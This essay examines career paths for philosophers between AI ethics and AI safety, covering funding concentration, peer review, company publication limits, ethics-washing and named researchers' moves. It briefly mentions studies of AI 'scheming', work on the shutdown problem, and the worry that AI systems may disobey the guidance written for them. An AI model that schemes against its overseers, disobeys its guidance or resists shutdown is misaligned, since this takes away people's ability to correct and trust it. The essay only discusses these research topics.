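A few donors fund most AI safety research and many of the programmes that train new researchers, according to an article in Transformer. Many of the people involved live in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, where they share offices and friends. Transformer discloses in the article that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, the largest of those donors. Transformer's criticism of its own funder's circle is some evidence of independence, though it also shows how few people write about AI safety from outside that circle.

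Critics worry that research topics spread because influential people like them. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a model computes its answers. Hendrycks has called the enthusiasm for it "misguided" and attributed that enthusiasm to Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Researchers in language processing complain that newcomers to the subject keep reinventing existing methods because they don't engage with academic conferences. Another group of researchers compares studies of AI "scheming" with the ape-language research of fifty years ago, in which scientists who hoped to find language were too ready to see it.

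David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, urged safety researchers outside universities to submit their work to machine learning conferences. In *Publish or perish*, Krueger (2023) reports three reasons they gave for not doing so: everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to. He suspected that staying unpublished also protects researchers from competition, since outsiders then have to come to them. But the post is a stylised account of a few conversations, so it can't show how common these attitudes were.

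Many researchers reply that peer review is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Several people who answered Krueger also thought forum comments were a better form of review. One, who had moved from neuroscience to publishing on LessWrong, called the wait for referees an insane slowdown. Another believed that he had reached far more neuroscientists through blogging and direct contact than he would have through journal articles.

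The complaint about speed is fair, but it justifies publishing before review, not skipping review. Anyone could read Thornley's draft five months before a journal accepted it. The main drawback of review is the time it takes from the author, which is serious for someone who expects transformative AI within two or three years. In return, review attracts readers who would otherwise ignore the work. One academic who replied to Krueger had shown LessWrong articles to people in machine learning, and some couldn't tell what the claims meant.

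The charge may also be going out of date. Commenters at Transformer said that most participants in MATS, a large training programme for safety researchers, now publish at major conferences, and that academia is insular too. They gave no figures, but a philosopher considering a particular organisation can check where its last ten papers appeared.

### Research inside companies

A company researcher has to satisfy the employer before any referee sees the work. According to Transformer, OpenAI and DeepMind began restricting what staff could publish around 2022, as they turned research into products. An anonymous former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. Most comments from outside the research team concerned how the work would look. People then avoided projects they thought the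 company would never let them publish, so rejected papers don't show the full extent of the suppression. A former OpenAI researcher added that claims about AI's benefits faced a much lower bar than claims about its dangers.

These are anonymous accounts of one company, and its rules may have changed. Still, the incentive they describe exists at any company that sells AI. It also makes a company researcher's publication list hard to interpret. If the list has no critical papers, outsiders can't tell whether the research found no problems or the company held back the papers that did.

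Edward Harcourt and David Leslie raised a related concern in WIRED about ethics-washing, in which AI companies use philosophers to look responsible. The Week quotes the fear that philosophical research is becoming an "extension of the marketing function" of the laboratories, and adds that even philosophers who are free to direct their own work ultimately answer to investors. Safety teams face a similar criticism. Transformer accuses companies of "safety-washing" when they warn that AI could be catastrophic and then present their own safety research as a reason to let them build it first.

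Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, replied in WIRED that good ethical advice needs inside information. That seems right, because someone who doesn't know how a company trained a model, or what it plans to release next month, will often give advice that is too general or too late. But access varies even among employees, and some told Transformer they had little more access than academics.

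Gabriel's reply also leaves the charge of ethics-washing largely unanswered, because a company can tell its philosophers everything and still ignore them. The best evidence against the charge would be a decision that a company changed, to its own disadvantage, because a philosopher objected. Confidentiality makes any such cases hard to show to outsiders. A candidate can at least ask who approves publications, how often they refuse, and whether employees may publish their work after leaving.

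### Whose money pays for university ethics?

Universities take corporate money too. In 2019 Facebook gave the Technical University of Munich $7.5 million to start an institute for ethics in AI. Some academics, including Kasirzadeh and Lederman, also hold company jobs, so they may be studying an industry that pays them. A university affiliation alone therefore doesn't show whether a critic or defender of AI companies is independent, though corporate ties don't prove that someone's conclusions are biased.

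The closest detailed case in philosophy involves another industry. *UnKoch my Philosophy Department* (Ciurria 2025) examines grants from the Charles Koch Foundation, which promotes free-market ideas. The foundation gave Bowling Green State University $1.6 million in 2019, partly to pay for two tenure-track jobs. The university used the grant to set up a new programme and put two philosophers who have received Koch money in charge of it. Some faculty members alleged that such funding had influenced an earlier hire. Ciurria compares this with medicine, where even a meal worth less than $20 from a drug company affects what doctors prescribe.

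The comparison is limited because researchers can count prescriptions, whereas Ciurria relies on a critical reading of a few works to argue that their conclusions suit the donor. Ciurria also accepts that the foundation may pick philosophers who already agree with it, but points out that this would still give those philosophers' views more room in the profession. The same could happen in AI ethics if companies funded work on transparency, for example, but not on their own market power. The field would then lean towards the companies' preferred topics even if every researcher were honest.

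Ciurria notes that the philosophy profession doesn't require philosophers to disclose their funding, and practice varied even among the fellowship's papers. Thornley's article lists three funders, including the Center for AI Safety. Goldstein and Robinson report no funding, although their article lists the Center in Goldstein's affiliation.

Unlike a company employee, a tenured philosopher doesn't need a communications department to approve a paper. Philosophers without tenure have less protection, particularly in company-funded posts. Anyone offered such a post should find out whether the sponsor has any say in hiring, renewal or the choice of research topics, and whether the university will publish the agreement.

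## What people who have moved between the fields advise

At least one philosopher has given up tenure to work for an AI company, and at least one has left industry for a university. Most philosophers who make such moves change employers but stay in the same field. Their choices are also poor evidence of what they would advise others to do, since a philosopher who left a tenured job may still think most colleagues should keep theirs.

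### Who moved where

Several of the moves appear in the Daily Nous list of philosophers in AI or in readers' comments on it. Lisa Miracchi Titus was a tenured associate professor at the University of Pennsylvania and is now an AI policy manager at Meta. Harvey Lederman took a smaller risk by keeping his teaching. He was on leave from the University of Texas when he announced that he would work on "alignment and character" at Anthropic. Pak-Hang Wong moved from industry to an academic job. David Kinney worked on responsible AI as a visiting researcher at Google from October 2023 to December 2024 while holding posts at Yale and then Washington University in St. Louis.

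Iason Gabriel made the clearest move from AI ethics to AI safety, because his subject changed from algorithmic bias to value alignment, which he works on at Google DeepMind. Amanda Askell didn't need to switch because she already shared the safety field's priorities, so her career is a less useful guide for an ethicist wondering whether to change. According to her *About Me*, she became involved in effective altruism around 2010. She wrote a PhD thesis on infinite ethics, the problem of comparing outcomes that contain infinite amounts of value, then joined OpenAI's policy team and later Anthropic.

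Social scientists have made similar moves, though nobody seems to keep a list. The political scientist Allan Dafoe left Yale for Oxford, where he founded the Centre for the Governance of AI, and later joined DeepMind.

Joe Carlsmith moved within AI safety, from its largest funder to a company. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) explains the decision. Carlsmith had spent nearly seven years researching how soon advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be, and left to help write the guidance that describes how Anthropic's model, Claude, should behave. Carlsmith raises the serious objection that most of the existential risk may come from AI systems that disobey their guidance, and better guidance wouldn't help with those. Carlsmith gives this some weight, but answers that badly written guidance could itself lead to disaster, and that the content of the guidance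 also matters for other risks, such as misuse by people seeking power.

Carlsmith settled the rules on publishing before starting at Anthropic. The company has to approve writing about Carlsmith's work there, but Carlsmith can publish anything else in a personal capacity, and would treat losing that freedom as a strong reason to leave. Other candidates could do the same. The financial arrangement is less reassuring. A reader of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* on LessWrong asked why someone whose work might show that a model was unsafe would accept shares in the company that sells it. Carlsmith had already promised to live in a way that would keep leaving, or a fall in the shares' value, affordable, but admitted that some risk of bias remained.

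Carlsmith wrote the post before starting the job, so we can read the reasoning without knowing how the move turned out. This is rare, because most people who publish career advice made a move that succeeded. A philosopher who spent two years on a grant and found no work afterwards is unlikely to write a post about it. Employers also give advice, but they have their own interests. The University of York reported that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has advised young people to study philosophy. A company gains from having more applicants to choose from, and loses nothing if most of them end up without a job.

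### Should philosophers go independent?

In August 2019 MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, took questions on the EA Forum in *Ask Me Anything!* (2019). Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI alignment for many years, asked about the lack of philosophers in the field. A follow-up comment became Dai's *Problems in AI Alignment that philosophers could potentially contribute to* (2019), which lists problems such as how an AI system should combine its users' conflicting preferences, what counts as correct philosophical reasoning, and what a given alignment proposal implicitly assumes about the nature of morality.

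Wei Dai also complained that the 80,000 Hours guide to philosophy careers pointed philosophers towards journalism and technology policy when they could be working on alignment. Arden Koehler, who wrote the guide, explained that those suggestions were for people who wanted to leave philosophy, and added some places where philosophers could work on AI. But she was reluctant to mention individual grants because she worried that people who couldn't get a philosophy job in a university or anywhere else would turn to independent research, which she thought would rarely be the right choice. Wei Dai answered that a typical safety organisation might not want to hire someone whose background was mainly in philosophy, so that person might first have to prove their value through independent research.

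Two of the places Koehler recommended, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute, have since closed, but companies now recruit philosophers openly. Meyer reports in *First the revenge of the trades, now the humanities are laughing* that Google DeepMind advertised a job titled "Philosopher" in April 2026, and relays the philosopher David Chalmers's view that demand for philosophers with AI training exceeds supply. Companies sometimes make offers before graduation, according to the summary of an Economist article in the University of Richmond's *Why Are Big AI Labs Hiring So Many Philosophers?* (2026).

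Wei Dai's reason for going independent has therefore weakened, at least for philosophers who already know something about AI. Koehler's worry has probably become more serious, because there is more competition. Transformer reports that applications to the MATS training programme rose about twentyfold in three years, and that getting in is now nearly as hard as getting into Harvard. Independent researchers also take time to become well known enough to be invited onto groups like the OECD working group on AI, according to the EA Forum user sean o h, who sits on it. A grant makes most sense for someone with a specific paper to write and a job or PhD to go back to.

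### The 2025 exchange

Wei Dai raised the question again in October 2025, in a comment on Toby Ord's post "How Well Does RL Scale?" The post was about how much AI improves when developers spend more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Wei Dai thought it a very bad sign that Ord, one of the few philosophers worried about AI, was doing work that people without philosophical training could do.

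In *All of Toby_Ord's Comments + Replies*, Ord took the point seriously. He was splitting his research time about evenly between AI scaling and more philosophical work on existential risk and the long-term future. He suspected the philosophy was generally more important, but it was harder to know whether it was on the right path, and fewer people wanted it. His job at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative also required him to produce research that other people found useful.

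Asked why so few philosophers work on alignment, Ord replied that 99% of academic philosophers haven't heard of these problems and probably wouldn't leave their own areas if they had. He guessed that about 50 engage with effective altruism or AI safety, but said that even they lack credible signals that anybody wants the work. He thought people in the field don't much want it and probably wouldn't use it in deploying AI unless the philosopher also worked hard to meet and persuade the right people.

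Chalmers was talking about a different kind of work when he discussed demand, so the two views are compatible even though they sound opposed. A company can be short of philosophers who understand language models and still have no use for a new theory of normativity. A job-seeker should ask which kind of work an employer wants.

Elliott Thornley, who has worked on the shutdown problem, also replied. Thornley finished a doctorate in 2022, then held a Center for AI Safety fellowship and a postdoc at the Global Priorities Institute, according to the University of Oxford's *Elliott Thornley*. While at the institute, Thornley wrote on a forum profile that the work had so far mostly been about the moral importance of future generations but would now mostly be about AI. Thornley has since been a postdoc at MIT, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Elliott Thornley*.

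Thornley had seriously considered working on questions like Wei Dai's but decided against it because they seemed important but intractable. Answering one would mean studying at least ten papers, and probably many more, then writing a book-length answer that few people would read. The author would probably still be unsure of the answer, and so would most other philosophers. In population ethics and decision theory, there are proofs that every possible answer has some unattractive consequence. Thornley's example was Derek Parfit, who spent decades on *On What Matters* trying to settle the main questions of ethics and persuaded very few colleagues.

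One reader argued that if the problems are this hard, the world should slow AI down until somebody has solved them. Thornley was more optimistic about waiting for AI systems that could help by setting out every view on a question, along with the objections and replies. Someone answered that philosophers who have read the same arguments already disagree about what follows from them, so a much longer list might not settle anything. That seems right for disputes that come down to basic intuitions, but setting out the arguments well could still expose plain mistakes.

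Wei Dai ended up asking for less, suggesting that philosophers could start by making the hard problems "more legible" to AI researchers, decision-makers and the public. Ord called this kind of work "robustly high value". Thornley agreed that it was valuable, mainly because it would make people more likely to use future AI systems to solve the problems. Most philosophers have already practised explaining clearly why something is difficult, through teaching undergraduates.

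### Two critics

Catherine Brewer thinks too many talented people stay in academic philosophy, while David Thorstad thinks too much money and attention go to existential risk.

Brewer gave up philosophy after studying it for three years, and has published notes with the alternative title "why I am also not a philosopher". They accept that useful philosophical work remains to be done on the long-term future, but think the profession makes it harder. Philosophers have to publish, and the discipline prefers neat puzzles to large, vague questions. Graduate students also spend four to six years among people with other goals, and can easily absorb those people's values and stop looking for other work. Brewer advises people who rank philosophy among their top two or three careers to treat it as "more like a top 10 option".

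Brewer also thinks that philosophical work by people outside universities has been more useful overall. They base this only on their own judgement, and they openly wonder whether the whole argument is sour grapes. Brewer has worked on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, since July 2024 (Coefficient Giving, *Catherine Brewer*). In the notes, they recommend policy and grantmaking as alternatives to philosophy, which is roughly the path they took. That is a reason for caution, though people often choose a path because they believe in it. The argument about graduate school is stronger than the one about track records, because anyone with friends in a PhD programme can check it.

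Thorstad, an assistant professor at Vanderbilt University, said on the podcast Into AI Safety in October 2025 that he began working on longtermism mostly because it was a job, a postdoc at the Global Priorities Institute in 2020. He stayed with the subject and became one of longtermism's most persistent critics. He thinks effective altruists have moved hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and perhaps billions, away from causes such as global health, where about $5,000 can save a life. He also thinks they have captured the term "AI safety", which makes it harder to fund work on other dangers such as military AI. When a very large funder enters a small academic field, he said, soon everyone "is saying what those very large funders want to hear".

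Effective altruists paid for Thorstad's postdoc, and at the time of the interview he had a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another donor to AI safety. This apparent counterexample doesn't refute a claim about a whole field, because donors could fund a few critics and still spend nearly all their money on people who agree with them. Thorstad does credit his donors with listening to critics. He also tells AI safety researchers to write proper papers and send them to journals. He had published only two responses to arguments for existential risk from AI, because he thought only two of the arguments had been worked out rigorously enough to answer.

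He prioritizes neither field. When asked for his most controversial opinion, he said, "Feed the hungry. Heal the sick." A philosopher who wants above all to do good should at least consider whether either AI career would do more good than that.

### Get tenure first and change topic later

This advice assumes that the philosopher will get tenure, that they will still want to change topic by then, that people in the new field will listen, and that there will still be useful work left.

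Becoming an established philosopher before turning to AI has worked for some. *Using reason, again and again* (Dizikes, 2026) profiles Brian Hedden, who finished a PhD at MIT in 2012, published a book on rationality in 2015 and recently returned to MIT, where he is connecting ethics and computing. An established philosopher like Hedden can start working on AI without first proving to colleagues that they are a philosopher.

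For someone just starting a PhD, the first assumption is most likely to be false, because permanent research posts are so scarce. Someone close to tenure has a better chance of a permanent post but more reason to doubt the second assumption. After ten years of writing about the metaphysics of time, for example, they may have come to want to keep writing about it. Brewer's worry about absorbing the profession's values applies here, as does Ord's remark that getting someone to change their life's work usually takes hours of conversation.

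Tenure protects people who say unpopular things, but philosophers may not need that protection to say what they want about AI. In the interview with Haimes, Thorstad freely criticised AI safety's donors, but he declined to give his opinion on a compact that the Trump administration had offered Vanderbilt, citing his lack of tenure.

### Go where the stakes are highest

People who follow this advice usually end up in AI safety, because extinction is about as bad as an outcome can be. Their reasoning assumes that the stakes are highest there, that one more philosopher can affect the outcome, and that the philosopher making the choice can get into a position to do so.

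Thorstad disputes the first claim. Suppose that the risk of extinction is 20% in this century and in every later one. Humanity would then survive four more centuries on average. Removing this century's risk completely would raise the average to five. An extra century is worth a great deal, but it is far less than the millions or billions of years that longtermists hope to protect. To protect that much time, the risk has to fall to almost nothing soon and stay there. Thorstad told Haimes that the most popular reason to expect this is that a superintelligent AI will protect us. He said this reason assumes that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate, for which he saw too little evidence. That was in October 2025, so anyone who relies on his judgement should check it against what AI has done since. His argument also doesn't count against reducing the risk for the sake of the eight billion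 people alive now.

Thornley, who works on AI safety full-time, has doubts about the second claim. Thornley thinks people should consider their chance of improving the outcome, rather than the chance of catastrophe, and also count the chance of making things worse. In an April 2026 post, Thornley argued that even if catastrophe is likely, AI safety can be a "Pascal's mugging", an offer that looks good only because it multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous reward.

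The choice depends heavily on how much one philosopher's career would lower the chance of extinction. If it lowers the chance by one in a billion, it saves eight lives in expectation, counting only people now alive. At Thorstad's figure of $5,000 a life, a $40,000 donation to global health would do as much. If it lowers the chance by one in a million, it saves 8,000 lives, and the equivalent donation is $40 million. Two people who agree about how dangerous AI is could therefore have reason to choose different careers, and neither has a good way to find out which number applies to them.

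New graduates have most reason to worry about the third claim. *The career and the community* (2019) describes an earlier round of the same advice, when effective altruists told people that direct work was "talent-constrained". Talented graduates with little experience took this to mean that organisations needed them, failed to find jobs and became disillusioned with the movement. Organisations can badly need a few experienced people and still reject nearly everyone who applies. The advice is much safer to follow for philosophers like Lederman, whom an employer already wants.

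### Choose topics that both fields credit

Value alignment is the obvious topic to work on, since the two fields overlap most there. Gabriel's career suggests that it can help someone move from one field to the other. The advice seems safe, because a paper that interests employers in both fields should be more useful to a philosopher than one that interests employers in only one.

But a piece of work won't necessarily earn credit in both fields just because both care about its topic. Philosophy journal editors and a safety team may both care about how an AI system should weigh its users' conflicting preferences, but the editors want a reply to the existing literature, while the team wants something it can test on a model next month. Even people inside AI safety disagree about which philosophy would help. One commenter on *Problems in AI Alignment that philosophers could potentially contribute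 to* agreed that philosophers could make important contributions, but offered a list of topics "almost entirely disjoint" from Wei Dai's, headed by a better account of what it means for a system to have goals.

The weakest assumption is therefore that one piece of work can satisfy both audiences. It is most likely to hurt a postdoc, who has perhaps two years to impress somebody and may not have time to write everything twice. Showing a one-page summary to someone from each field before starting would help, because the postdoc would learn within a week if either of them can't see why the work matters.

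The advice also suits some interests badly. A philosopher may care most about what a government owes people its software wrongly accused of fraud, a topic that AI ethicists value and AI safety researchers mostly don't. That philosopher could become more employable by switching to value alignment, but would be competing with people who find it fascinating.
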